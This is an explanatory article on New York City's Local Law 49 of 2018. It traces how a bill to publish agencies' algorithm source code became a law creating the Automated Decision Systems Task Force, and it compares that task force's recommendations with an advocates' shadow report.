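# New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 and the Automated Decision Systems Task Force

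## How a bill to publish source code became a task force law

Local Law 49 of 2018 required New York City's mayor to convene a task force of experts and advocates on the computer systems that city agencies use in making decisions. The Automated Decision Systems Task Force had 18 months to recommend how the city should explain these systems' decisions, check the systems for bias, tell the public about them and archive them. The City Council passed the law on December 11, 2017, and it took effect on January 11, 2018, without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature. The law did not change how any agency's software worked or what the public could see of it. The August 2017 version of the bill would have required agencies to publish their code.

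### The terms, and why the subject was live in 2017

While the bill was pending, Education Week defined an algorithm as a set of rules to solve a problem. People may write the rules, or a computer may derive them from past data. An automated decision system (ADS) is a computerized algorithm that makes decisions or helps officials make them. The law, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), concerns the systems that city agencies use in decisions affecting the public. Source code is the human-readable instructions that make up a computer program.

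A system has a disproportionate impact when its effects fall more heavily on people of a particular race, age, gender or other protected category, even if nobody intends it. The New York Civil Liberties Union, or NYCLU, told the Council how this can happen. A system that scores the danger to a child may factor in a parent's history of mental health care, and so penalize parents for having sought treatment. A system trained on old police records learns where officers made arrests, which may differ from where crime happens. The police in Oakland, California decided against such a program after a study found it would have sent officers disproportionately to poorer, minority neighborhoods for drug crimes, although public health data suggested that drug crime was spread much more widely.

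The bill's sponsor, James Vacca, represented part of the Bronx, chaired the Council's Committee on Technology and was in his last term. In an interview for New York Nonprofit Media's *Secret Formulas* (2017), he recalled working as a district manager in the borough in the 1980s, when staffing formulas blocked his requests for more police officers. Three decades later he still did not know how the police department decided the number of officers in each station house. He had a similar grievance about a formula that the New York City-RAND Institute devised for the Fire Department in the 1970s. Officials reportedly relied on it when they shut firehouses in the Bronx, at a time when arson was spreading through the borough.

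Vacca also credited ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that had investigated racial bias in software for scoring criminal defendants. In one pair of cases, the software rated a black woman who had briefly taken a bike from a neighbor's yard as more likely to commit a future crime than a white man with a long record who had been arrested for shoplifting. The judge set a higher bond for the woman and later could not recall whether her score had affected the decision. This matters for any law on such software because, when it only assists an official, even the official may be unable to say what it contributed.

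In September 2017, within weeks of the bill's introduction, ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported that scientists and former crime lab employees doubted the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program the city's chief medical examiner's office had created to interpret complex DNA samples. The lab had used it in thousands of criminal cases. Its inventors had acknowledged a 30 percent margin of error in one key input, and the program could not account for relatives sharing DNA. No other lab in the country had adopted it. The code had been secret for years. In October a federal judge granted ProPublica's motion to lift a protective order, and ProPublica published the code. By December the city had stopped using the tool on new cases, but the chief medical examiner, Barbara Sampson, told council members that her office was "totally confident" in its past methods, and officials saw no need to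 reopen old cases.

People could already request such information under the state's Freedom of Information Law, but the process was slow. *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice* (Levinson-Waldman, 2017) describes a request that this law and policy institute filed with the New York City Police Department (NYPD) in July 2016. The request concerned predictive policing, software that estimates where crime will occur or who will commit it. The department expected to spend about $45 million on the technology over five years. It refused the request in a one-page letter and then denied an appeal. It began to release documents only after the Brennan Center sued in December, and those documents did not include the source code.

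### The August bill and its critics

Vacca introduced Int. 1696 on August 24, 2017. According to Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*, the bill would have added 71 words to the city's open data law. Every agency that used algorithms or other automated processing to target services, impose penalties or police people would have had to publish the source code on its website. It would also have had to let members of the public submit data to the system and receive the results, which the bill called "self-testing". A defense lawyer could, in principle, have entered data for an invented defendant, changed one fact and checked whether the score changed. Agencies would have had four months to comply.

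The Committee on Technology heard testimony on October 16, in a larger room than planned because so many people came. Vacca said no meeting of the committee had ever drawn more. Columbia Journalism Review reported that nobody present disputed the goal of transparency, only how to reach it.

The administration's main worry was security. Don Sunderland, a deputy commissioner in the city's information technology department, warned that the bill would show "bad actors" how to attack crucial systems. He thought the danger was greatest for older software, for which the city might struggle even to identify the relevant source code. *Algorithmic transparency legislation hearing 10/16/17* (abehmiel, 2017), an attendee's rough and admittedly incomplete notes, records how programmers in the audience replied. One cited OpenSSL, a public code library that secures much of the internet's traffic, and a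 company whose users had found and fixed a flaw in its published code that could have destroyed data. A Google employee, speaking as a private citizen, said that the city's objections concerned existing programs and that the city could build new ones to be open from the start.

The last reply seems the best. Popular open code is safer partly because many programmers depend on it and read it, and an aging city program would have had few such readers. Sunderland's point about old systems was therefore a much better reason to treat old and new software differently than to exempt both.

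Officials also feared that people would "game" the systems once they understood them, for instance by inventing data to get the answer they wanted from a program that allocates city services. The police had made a similar argument in the Brennan Center's lawsuit, saying that criminals could use the code to work out where officers would patrol. Levinson-Waldman called that risk remote. Predictive programs pick out limited areas where officers should spend part of a shift, and they do not reveal where each officer is at every moment. This addresses the police argument but is less reassuring about benefits programs, where an applicant who knows which entries trigger a fraud check can alter the application.

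Witnesses also disagreed about vendors' trade secrets. Taline Sanassarian of Tech:NYC, a trade group with about 500 industry members, said that forcing companies to publish the proprietary code on which many had built their businesses could have a "chilling effect" on their willingness to work for the city. Hidalgo (2017), in *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, argued on behalf of the civic technology group BetaNYC that neither copyright nor trade secrets should ever stand in the way of accountable government. Other witnesses saw the issue as a purchasing problem and said that the city, as the customer, could write openness into its contracts.

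Ellen Goodman, a Rutgers law professor who helped to prepare expert testimony for the hearing, suggested in Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model* that independent auditors could test the software for bias and the city could tell people what factors a system considers, without anyone publishing the source code. This would have addressed much of the vendors' complaint and some of the worry about gaming, but the public would have had to rely on the auditors.

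The most damaging criticism of the August text came from people who liked its aim. According to abehmiel's notes, a research fellow from Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in the city, called the proposal bold but said that publishing code would not guarantee that a system was accurate or suited to its purpose. The fellow added that letting people test the systems themselves raised privacy questions and would burden the agencies, because it usually takes thousands of queries to learn how a closed system behaves.

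A witness from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy went further, proposing that agencies publish details of how they collected their data, statistical summaries of it, and synthetic data, meaning artificial records that preserve the broad patterns of the real ones while protecting the people in them. The same algorithm can give different results after training on different data, so the code alone is not enough to explain what a system does.

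Kagan similarly said that most people could learn nothing from the DNA software's published code, and that the public came to understand the software's implications through a 60-page review by a master's student in computer science. But the student could not have written that review while the code was secret, so publishing it still helped people who could not understand the code themselves.

The hearing also showed how little the city knew about its own systems. Abehmiel's notes record that the city had no comprehensive list of its data analytics teams. Craig Campbell of the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics said a list of algorithms would be hard to draw up, partly because "if you use a computer program, you're using an algorithm." In written testimony, Hidalgo asked for a central catalog with each algorithm's purpose, its documentation and a contact person. Vacca asked whether the administration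 would accept a body to oversee the use of algorithms.

### From disclosure to a task force

Both ideas appeared in the next draft. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) is the main account of that draft. It is a shadow report that advocates and researchers published through the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University. Its editor, Rashida Richardson, had testified for the original bill on behalf of the NYCLU, so the account comes from a participant who had taken a side.

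The draft, one of several that circulated in October and November 2017, dropped the general duty to publish source code. It required the mayor to publish a list of all automated decision systems that agencies used, describing each system's purpose and the decisions it made or assisted. The mayor also had to publish a plan for how and where to release technical information about a given system or, failing that, a detailed statement of the legal or other obstacles to releasing it. The draft also created a task force to study the wider questions.

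This version responded to the hearing's objections. A list of systems and their purposes would not have given hackers a roadmap, and a vendor's code could have stayed secret if the city explained why. New Yorkers would still have learned which systems existed, which they could not otherwise find out. This makes the next step harder to explain by the objections alone.

On December 7 the committee adopted Int. 1696-A, which kept the task force and removed every disclosure requirement, including the list. Richardson attributes the change to "legislative negotiations" without saying who asked for what. The copy in the New York City Council's file on the bill has a drafting stamp of December 1, so the text was ready days before the vote. The final law did not compel disclosure of proprietary or law enforcement information, and the city did not have to follow the task force's recommendations.

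The final bill covered more subjects, though. It gave the task force three questions that the August text had not addressed: how to explain a decision to the person it affected, how to test for disproportionate impact and how to help people whom a biased system had harmed. Witnesses had raised versions of all three in October. The Bronx Defenders, a public defense office, wanted the city to assess the fairness of any algorithm before courts used it, and a graduate student asked what redress people would have when a system went wrong.

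Observers disagreed about whether the change was worthwhile. Kagan thought the new version more meaningful, because it made the agencies and companies behind the systems, rather than the public, responsible for explaining them. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University, was disappointed. She told Government Technology that the city had chosen a task force "because it was the uncontroversial path", and that the body had no power to investigate. Vacca described the changes as a normal part of legislating and said, "I knew my bill was ambitious." Powles was right about what the text itself required, whereas Kagan's favorable reading depends on the city adopting good recommendations later.

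### A law without a signature

The full Council approved Int. 1696-A by 47 votes to 0 on December 11, 2017. The other four members were absent, according to the New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2017).

After the Council passes a bill, the mayor has 30 days to sign or veto it, or it becomes law without a signature. The Council can override a veto with a two-thirds majority, and this bill had far more support than that. Harihareswara (2017), a programmer who had testified in October, wrote in the blog post *Bill 1696 and Learning Old Systems* that people were saying that week that the mayor would almost certainly sign the bill or let it become law without a signature. The mayor scheduled a hearing for December 18 with more than 20 bills on the agenda, and Harihareswara expected it to be a formality.

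Mayor de Blasio let the bill become law without his signature. The Corporation Counsel's office, the city's law department, certified that he had "neither approved nor disapproved" it within thirty days. Counted from December 11, that period ended on January 10, 2018, and the Council's file lists January 11 as the enactment date. The City Clerk certified that the mayor returned the bill unsigned on January 17.

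Several published accounts nevertheless say that de Blasio signed the bill. Fordham IPLJ's *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms*, for example, says he did so on January 11. The bill did become law that day, but without his signature. Richardson correctly reports that there was no signature but dates the law to January 17, the day the bill was returned. The shadow report's own deadline for convening the task force, May 11, is 120 days after January 11, not January 17.

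Neither the certificates nor the Council's file explains why the mayor did not act on the bill. In the fall his office had said that it supported the bill's intent but objected to its scope. That comment was about the August text, and by January the publication requirement had been removed. It would be guesswork to attribute the missing signature to opposition or indifference.

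## The task force's members, deadlines and powers

Under Local Law 49, Mayor de Blasio or his designee appointed every member of the task force, including the chair. The New York City Council required him to include experts in the fairness, accountability and transparency of automated decision systems, and people from charities that represent New Yorkers affected by agencies' systems. The Council set no number of members and no minimum share of outsiders, and, as Harihareswara noticed in December 2017, it gave itself no say in the appointments. The law also covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, so he chose both the people who ran the systems and the people who would study them.

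### The members

Others could only suggest members. Vacca sent the mayor a list of names four days after the Council's vote, and a coalition of advocates and researchers sent its own on January 22, 2018. According to Richardson, the mayor chose several people on the coalition's list, including Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who had testified at the October 2017 hearing, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

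The mayor did not follow the coalition's advice on conflicts of interest. The coalition had asked him to avoid appointing agencies that faced lawsuits or public criticism over their systems, and had named the police department, the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice and the medical examiner's office. He appointed the first two. Council Member Peter Koo, who chaired the Committee on Technology after Vacca, later asked whether the city had considered this advice, in a letter that appears in AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). There was a case for seating the police, since it is hard to write workable procedures for police software without anyone who knows how officers use it. But it also gave a say to an agency that was then in court over its refusal to release records.

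*Mayor de Blasio Announces First-in-Nation Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Systems* (New York City Office of the Mayor, 2018) named twelve outside members and two co-chairs, and listed six agencies that would send representatives. The city did not publish the representatives' names until February 2019, after outside members had complained about how little was on the task force's website.

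The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) listed 17 members and three co-chairs in its official report, published that November. All three were city officials: Jeff Thamkittikasem, who directed the Mayor's Office of Operations and served as chair; Brittny Saunders of the Commission on Human Rights; and Kelly Jin, the city's chief analytics officer. Six members came from the agencies responsible for children's services, education, social services, transportation, criminal justice and policing. The other eleven included academics, civil rights advocates and Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, the trade group that had objected to publishing vendors' code. Koo's letter of April 2019 gives the number of members as 18, probably because it included Judith Germano, a cybersecurity lawyer whom the task force thanked in its report as a former member.

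Outsiders thus held a narrow majority, eleven of the twenty members, counting the co-chairs. This may have given them little control over the report, because the law set no voting rule and Thamkittikasem told the Council that his own office would draft it. Koo asked whether the task force could publish a report that most members disapproved of, and whether it would print dissents.

Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who attended in 2018 in place of his employer, Afaf Nasher of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, gave the most critical account of the staff's influence. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn and O'Sullivan (2019) told the City Council that city staff repeatedly asked members to approve plans and wording that officials had already settled. They also said that an outside body, the Jane Family Foundation, had supplied draft policy documents for much of the first year and had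 begun writing the report, until members complained. The official report describes the staff's work as administrative support that freed members to consider broader questions. Every member was an unpaid volunteer with another job, so the task force would have needed substantial staff help under any arrangement.

### The deadlines

The mayor had until May 11, 2018, 120 days after the law took effect, to convene the task force. He announced it on May 16, five days late. The first meeting may have been later still. Richardson says the task force convened during the summer, whereas the official report gives May. The law set no penalty for missing the deadline.

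The task force had 18 months from its establishment to submit a report to the mayor and the speaker of the Council. Koo gave the deadline as November 16, 2019, 18 months after the announcement. The mayor had to publish the report within ten days of receiving it. He released it on November 19, which was in time if the task force submitted it on the last day allowed.

The task force had to dissolve 60 days after submitting its report, which was January 15, 2020, counting from November 16. Its members therefore had about two months to ask the city, as a body, what it was doing with their recommendations.

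### Closed meetings and the final clause

The law did not require the task force to meet in public. It allowed the mayor, his designee or the chair to limit who attended or took part in a meeting if the discussion might involve information whose disclosure would break the law, interfere with policing, endanger public health or safety, or reveal a company's proprietary information.

The city kept the task force's regular meetings private and released no recordings or minutes. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) describes a letter in which advocates complained that the task force was beginning to resemble the opaque algorithms it was supposed to make more transparent. Officials replied that privacy let members speak openly. This is a common reason for closing a meeting. It is not one of the four reasons in the law, but the city did not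 need one of those because this law did not require it to open the meetings.

The law's final clause begins, "Nothing herein shall require compliance with the task force's recommendations." It adds that the law does not require any disclosure that would do one of the same four kinds of harm. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organization, read the two parts together, so that an agency could disregard a recommendation if following it would, for example, interfere with a police investigation. The official report treats every recommendation as advisory. The city's reading fits the grammar better, because the list of harms qualifies only "such disclosure". The choice makes little practical difference, because even on the Fund's reading, no other clause obliged an agency to follow the task force's recommendations.

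Richardson objects that the exemptions are too broad and leave too much to the agencies' own judgment. The law does not specify who decides whether a disclosure would endanger the public. The Legal Defense Fund warned that the police had already used the argument about interference to withhold records under the state's Freedom of Information Law. Ángel Díaz of the Brennan Center told the task force that in his organization's lawsuit over predictive policing, a judge ordered the police department to release many of the records, but it took almost a year to produce some of them.

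Oddly, these exemptions excused agencies from a duty that the law did not impose. The Council had dropped the disclosure requirements from the bill, so the task force's report was the only document that anyone had to publish.

The law also did not require any agency to answer the task force's questions, hand over documents or describe its systems in private. The Council seems to have expected members to see sensitive material, since it let the chair close meetings for that purpose, but it gave them no way to get it. The advocates' letter of January 2018 had asked the mayor to direct particular agencies and staff to cooperate. He appointed the heads of all the agencies concerned, so he could presumably have done this without a change in the law.

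### The dispute over information

By the fall of 2018, members from outside government were complaining that the city would not tell them which automated decision systems it used. The task force was spending most of its time defining that term.

The task force made some progress with a form called an ADS Card, which asked the people who built or ran a system for specific details about it. The form drew on research into "model cards", short documents that describe a model's purpose, its performance and the data its makers used. Agencies could have filled in ADS Cards without publishing any code. At the start of 2019 the city had the task force abandon them. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) called the cards a promising effort and said the reasons for dropping them remained unclear. Barocas, an information scientist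 at Cornell and Microsoft Research, was also a member of the task force.

They testified at a Committee on Technology oversight hearing on April 4, 2019, when more than ten of the task force's 18 months had passed. Thamkittikasem told the committee that the task force would not produce a list of the city's algorithms. He said that working out which tools the law covered had been essential and had taken longer than expected. Under questioning, the chairs admitted that the task force had not agreed on a definition and had not reviewed any of the city's systems.

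Stoyanovich and Barocas said that, despite numerous requests, "the City has not identified even a single system." The day before, officials had suggested that they might provide two examples at some unspecified date. The two members argued that a report based on hypothetical systems would be too abstract to apply. They agreed that privacy and security mattered, but said that members could not weigh these concerns against openness without basic details of real systems and the specific objection in each case. They asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to amend the law to give members legal authority to request them. They also asked the Council to allow more time if the work needed it. The law's text, as reprinted in the task force's November report, contains neither change.

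A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published its own chart of systems the city was known to use, compiled from news reports and public documents. Koo followed with a long list of questions, including which two examples the city would provide and whether it had considered removing personal details from the material, as the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics already did with its data.

According to the official report, members disagreed about reviewing examples. Some thought it essential, while others doubted that they could identify which tools met the law's broad definition, or worried that showing the tools to members might raise legal, privacy, proprietary or security problems. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that Whittaker rejected the suggestion that the definition was the obstacle. She seems to have been right on this narrow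 point. An unclear definition makes it hard to compile a complete list, but it does not justify withholding a clear case. The police department's predictive software was a clear case under any definition on offer.

The privacy and security concerns were more serious, but sometime after the April hearing the task force developed a legal review procedure to address them. It used the procedure to examine four systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. If lawyers could clear a police system for members to see, they could probably have cleared one in 2018. The official report does not name the four systems or describe what members learned from them. Richardson gives a different account, in which many agencies either resisted or gave selective information about one system. The shadow report was written in anticipation of the official report, so its contributors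 may not have known about all four.

After the report came out, Cahn described delays and obfuscation, then "outright denials" by the spring of 2019, in a Fast Company article titled *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. He also wrote that the city already had model cards for dozens of systems and kept them from the task force.

A city spokesman responded in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* that Cahn had stood in for his employer at only three of several dozen meetings, working sessions, forums and roundtables. The spokesman said Cahn had "completely misrepresented the facts" and misunderstood the task force's legal mandate.

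Cahn left in January 2019, so he did not see the spring's events from inside, although he says he stayed in close touch with members. The spokesman's total also includes forums and roundtables held after Cahn left. Two sitting members had told the Council in April that the city withheld information about its systems, which is Cahn's main point. Cahn is the only source for the claim about dozens of model cards. The spokesman did not explain the mistake about the mandate, but the law gave members no right to the information Cahn wanted.

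### The forums and community sessions

For most of the first year, the public could reach the task force only by email or a web form. On March 1, 2019, the New York Civil Liberties Union and its partners warned in their *Letter to the Automated Decision Systems Task Force* that time for meaningful public involvement was running out. On March 27 the task force announced two public forums at New York Law School in Manhattan and a series of community meetings.

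The first forum, on fairness and accountability, took place on April 30, and the second, on transparency, on May 30. Each began with two hours of expert testimony, during which only task force members could ask questions, and ended with an hour reserved for the public. According to the official report, the forums were free and livestreamed, and the task force posted videos and transcripts.

Nobody had signed up to comment at the first forum, so members of the advocates' coalition used the time to question the task force about its secrecy and lack of outreach. Richardson reports that outside members answered candidly and that the chairs then ended the public part 30 minutes early without explanation. Twelve people spoke at the second forum. Task force members openly disagreed with one another there, including about a checklist the city had just published for deciding whether a tool is an automated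 decision system.

The two reports give different counts of the meetings that followed. The official report first gives a total of seven public meetings, but then describes the two forums and "six additional community sessions", which makes eight. It lists a tenants' association in Brooklyn, a library in Queens, a college in the Bronx, a Jewish center on Staten Island and two sessions at a city youth event. Counting the two youth event sessions as one would give seven. Richardson lists only three community meetings, in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx. She describes the Brooklyn meeting separately, as a visit by one co-chair and one member to tenants who had testified in May about their landlord's plan to install facial recognition. She does not mention the youth event.

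According to the official report, the task force kept the sessions small so that residents could talk about their own experience in a more intimate setting. But Richardson says that the task force never advertised them on its website, although Koo had asked it to list the Queens meeting. The only notices for that meeting were at the library and on Koo's Twitter account, and few people came.

The official report says that the task force collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, advocates, experts and its own members, but doesn't break them down by source. It acknowledges that the communities the task force most wanted to hear from often had more pressing concerns, and that conversations went best when they were about a policy area people already knew. The Legal Defense Fund had raised a more basic problem in June 2019, asking how residents could usefully comment on the city's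 systems without knowing which ones agencies used or how they worked.

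## The six questions the law asked and the answers it received

Local Law 49 required recommendations on six subjects, and all six depended on what counted as an automated decision system (ADS). The New York City Council defined an ADS as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that people use to make decisions or to help make them. The Council listed machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from data, as only one example. An ADS counted as an agency ADS only if a city agency used it in decisions on rules, policies or actions that affected the public.

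### A definition that could cover a spreadsheet

To illustrate the problem, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force described an employee who enters data in a spreadsheet, adds it up with a formula and looks at the total. On a literal reading of the definition, that employee might be using an ADS. Some members wanted to keep the definition this broad so that every important tool would be reviewed. Others thought this would distract the city from the software the Council had in mind and make the recommendations unworkable.

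The spreadsheet example proves less than it seems to, because the six recommendations concerned agency systems that affect the public. They would not cover a sum of last month's paper orders, but they would, and should, cover a sum of the points that decide who gets a benefit. MuckRock likewise pointed out that an Excel formula could change someone's life if an agency used it to weight the factors in benefit eligibility.

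Some advocates, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, thought the definition was too narrow. In June 2019 comments, which the AI Now Institute later compiled, the Fund preferred a definition that the coalition of advocates and researchers had sent the task force in August 2018. That definition covered any "software, system, or process" that aims to aid or replace human decisions. Since it does not mention computers, it might also cover a paper scoring sheet.

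The members discussed alternatives for months but never agreed on one. They decided instead to propose criteria for ranking systems by priority, so that the city could start with the most important ones without defining exactly which systems were covered.

### A citywide body to settle the details

The task force made eight recommendations, which it divided into 27 parts. It labeled each part with the legal requirements the part addressed, except for ten that addressed none of the six, which it labeled "general".

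The task force's central proposal was a new body within city government, which it called the "Organizational Structure". This body would write citywide guidelines, advise agencies, take questions from the public and develop a method for detecting disproportionate impact. The task force said the body should have enough staff and money but did not say who should run it.

Members disagreed about whether to give the body enforcement powers over agencies and about what it could lawfully do. The report lists only the functions that everyone could accept. In its August 2018 letter, the coalition had asked for a permanent, independent body that could act against agencies that broke the rules. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, a 2021 law journal note by Bunnell, similarly argued for a commission that could write rules, decide disputes and enforce its decisions. The disagreement mattered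 because the task force expected agencies to assess their own software, and an advisory body can help a willing agency find problems but can do little if the agency doesn't want to find them.

Richardson's shadow report offered its own answer on each subject. Most of its proposals first appeared in the August 2018 letter, so the task force had had them for over a year. In brief, the two sets of answers were:

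| Subject | Task force | Shadow report |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems to cover | Rank systems by priority | Broad definition, with a public record of exclusions |
| Explanations | Existing channels and an online portal | Reply within 20 days, or five business days on critical issues |
| Disproportionate impact | Agency assessments under central protocols | Public justification for a system that fails a numerical test |
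| Redress for harm | Officials meet and plan a response | Stop or redesign the system, and a right to sue |
| Public information | Reports on the highest-priority systems first | A list of every system, without exceptions |
| Archiving | Unresolved | Records of changes, and access for researchers |

### The family with a sixth-choice school

When Council Member Vacca argued for his bill in October 2017, he gave the example of a child assigned to their sixth-choice high school. He said the family had a right to know how the algorithm had produced that result.

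The Department of Education appears to meet the law's definition of an agency, because the mayor chooses the schools chancellor, who runs it. A lawyer might contest this, since state law gives the school system its own legal standing. In practice, the city treated the department as covered. The department's general counsel sat on the task force, and one of the four systems members examined belonged to the department.

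Publishing the matching algorithm would not have helped the family much, because it was already public. Neil Dorosin, who had helped introduce the matching process as a school official, told Education Week that it was the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which anyone could look up on Wikipedia. The department's high school directory also gave each school's admissions rules. Dorosin said that many people still didn't understand the process and that this was a problem.

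In outline, the algorithm has every student apply to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A school drops an applicant it was holding if a higher-ranked one arrives. The rounds continue until every student either has a place or has run out of choices.

A child who gets their sixth choice was therefore turned down by five schools, each of which filled its seats with applicants it ranked higher. The family can learn this from public sources, but not how those five schools ranked their child or whether the department ran the process correctly.

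### Which systems to cover

The law called for criteria for deciding which agency systems the other procedures should cover. The task force listed 13 factors, including whether the system uses machine learning or personal information, how easily someone can explain it, what it saves the city, and how large and lasting its effects are. The new body would turn these factors into guidelines, and agencies would use them to identify their highest-priority systems.

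The task force did not weight the factors, and it is not always clear whether a factor calls for more or less scrutiny. Large savings might be a reason to examine a system closely, since the agency will be reluctant to give it up, or a reason to leave it alone. The school match handles personal information and affects years of a child's life, but it uses a published method and no machine learning. The family could not tell from the list whether the match would rank high or low. Some members had wanted a more specific framework, but the task force concluded that this would take more time and that the right questions might vary by agency.

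The coalition would have settled the point with a definition. Richardson's definition covers any tool that produces scores, classifications or recommendations for decisions affecting human welfare, such as educational opportunities. Agencies could exclude trivial tools, such as short-lived Excel formulas, but would have to publish the exclusions with reasons, and the public could challenge them. This handles the spreadsheet problem better than a private ranking does, because outsiders can see what an agency has left out. It would also take more work, although agencies could exclude whole categories at once.

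### Explanations for the people affected

The law required the task force to recommend a procedure for requesting and receiving an explanation of a decision and its basis. The task force mostly built on existing channels, such as agency hotlines, appeals and the state's Freedom of Information Law. It added guidelines to help staff answer questions about software, and a single online portal where people could ask about particular decisions.

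The family could have used the portal, but the task force set no deadline for a reply and did not specify what a reply had to include. It also did not propose that agencies tell people when software was used in deciding their case. Someone who loses a benefit may not know there is a system to ask about, unlike parents of high school applicants, who already know about the match.

The coalition wanted agencies to answer requests for explanations within 20 days, or within five business days on critical issues such as public benefits, and to say in each reply how to appeal. It also wanted them to publish how many explanations people requested, how many led to a challenge and how those challenges ended.

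The August 2018 letter said that a reply should explain "the specific determination in question". This item is missing from the list of contents in Richardson, which covers general descriptions of the system's function and purpose and of how staff use it. The missing item matters most to the family, who need to know where their child ranked at each of the five schools and the lowest rank that each school admitted. The department could tell them this without identifying any other student.

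### Tests for disproportionate impact

The law's list of protected categories includes age, race, caregiver status and citizenship status. The task force recommended that agencies assess their highest-priority systems for differences between groups, using protocols from the new body. At a minimum, agencies would check for differences in outcomes and in error.

That minimum is one of the more concrete parts of the report. The distinction is useful for predictive software, which may flag two groups equally often but be wrong about one of them much more often. It matters less for the school match, which doesn't predict anything. The task force did not say how big a difference should cause concern or how soon assessments should begin. Agencies could bring in outside experts but did not have to.

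The shadow report's sample standard resembles the four-fifths rule that US regulators have used to screen hiring practices. Under that rule, a group's success rate is a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Suppose 60 percent of one group of students and 42 percent of another got one of their top three schools. The second rate is 70 percent of the first, so the match would fail the test. The department would then have to stop using the match or explain publicly why it was necessary and why no less discriminatory alternative existed. The wording in Richardson is loose, though, because it applies the test to rates that vary "by four-fifths or more", which, read literally, would catch only very large gaps.

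A numerical test also needs the right data. The city already had to publish the demographics of enrolled students, but as the AI Now Institute told the task force in June 2019, those figures do not show who applied to a school and was turned away. The institute asked for students' choices and the resulting matches. Without both, nobody can tell whether segregation comes from the schools that families list or from the way schools rank applicants, since either could produce a segregated result even if the algorithm followed its rules perfectly.

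If the department could not release the data without compromising privacy, the shadow report recommended that it give the data to an independent evaluator and hold a public hearing on the findings. The family could not learn any of this from its own case, because being assigned a sixth choice once is not evidence of bias.

### Redress for harm

On redress, the Council asked what should happen when a system harms someone, but only if the city has found that the system disproportionately affects a protected group. This part of the law would not apply if a programming error sent children of every background to the wrong schools.

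The AI Now Institute told the task force that a school matching error had led the city to send false rejections to 144 students who had applied to a sought-after high school. Families could appeal an assignment only for set reasons, such as medical hardship, and a system error was not one of them.

The task force proposed that, when an assessment suggested an "unintended or unjustifiable" impact, city officials and the agency should meet promptly and plan how to reduce or eliminate it. It did not say what people already harmed should receive. It listed this proposal under the question about detecting impact, not the one about redress. Under redress, it listed the new body and the channels for inquiries and challenges, including the portal, which would tell people where else they could seek a remedy. *Detecting and Mitigating Potential Bias in Automated Decision Systems*, a generally favorable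 review by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found the content of the protocols "largely unexplored".

The coalition went much further. Under its proposal, an agency would have to stop using a harmful system at once if the agency had a comparable process without automation. If stopping would do more harm, the agency would have to announce a redesign and involve the affected communities within the first 90 days. The city presumably could not match all its students by hand on short notice, so it would probably have to redesign the school match rather than stop using it.

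Richardson also proposes that the Council let people sue when an agency's use of an ADS injures them, whereas the August 2018 letter had limited this right to cases of discrimination. The broader right would cover a family harmed by a simple error, though the family might prefer a cheaper remedy. The shadow report asks the Department of Education to let students appeal an assignment that may have resulted from a fault in the system.

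### Information for the public

The law called for a process that would let the public "meaningfully assess" how each agency system worked and how the city used it, with technical information where appropriate. The task force recommended that agencies send the new body reports on their systems. The reports could include a system's name and purpose, the types of data it used, a description of its source code and any test results. After a legal and security review, the city would publish the reports, first for the highest-priority systems and later for other higher-priority ones.

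The Council had asked for information about "each" system, but the task force promised it for only some. It set no date for the first publication, and its repeated qualification "where possible" gave agencies considerable discretion. Some members had wanted to require a detailed list of facts about every system, including the reason for using it. Most members agreed that companies' proprietary restrictions could keep important information from the public, but the task force left that problem for further review.

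The coalition wanted the city to list every system online and in print at public libraries, with a description of its purpose, the people it affected and how to challenge its decisions. This revived the list that the Council had dropped from the bill in 2017. No system would be exempt from the list, and an agency that wanted to withhold technical details would have to justify this to the Council and the comptroller, the city's chief financial officer. The shadow report also recommended barring future contracts that prevented disclosure, and requiring agencies to assess a system's likely effects and invite public comment before buying or building it.

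A list would be most useful to people who don't know that a system exists. The family knows about the match and needs a clear explanation of it. The task force had a good answer to this need, which was for the new body to publish plain-language material and train agency staff to explain their systems. Julia Stoyanovich, a member of the task force, said in PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) that the sections on public education were very important and that the report was "significant progress", though she still criticized the city over access to its systems.

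### Archiving

On archiving, the Council asked only whether a procedure was feasible for preserving the systems, the data from which they derived their predictions, and the data that agencies fed into them.

The task force gave no clear answer on archiving and put it in a chapter of unresolved topics. It asked which parts of a system the city could keep, for what purpose, for how long, in what form and at what cost. It recommended best practices on keeping data and said the city should archive old versions of the reports it published about its systems, but an old description of a program is not enough to check what the program did.

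Archiving looks fairly easy for the school match. The algorithm gives the same result whenever it starts from the same lists, rankings and numbers of seats, so the department could save those with that year's version of the program and run the match again if a family disputed the result. This would be harder for a system that keeps learning from new data. The task force could have recommended archiving for the simple cases and left the others undecided.

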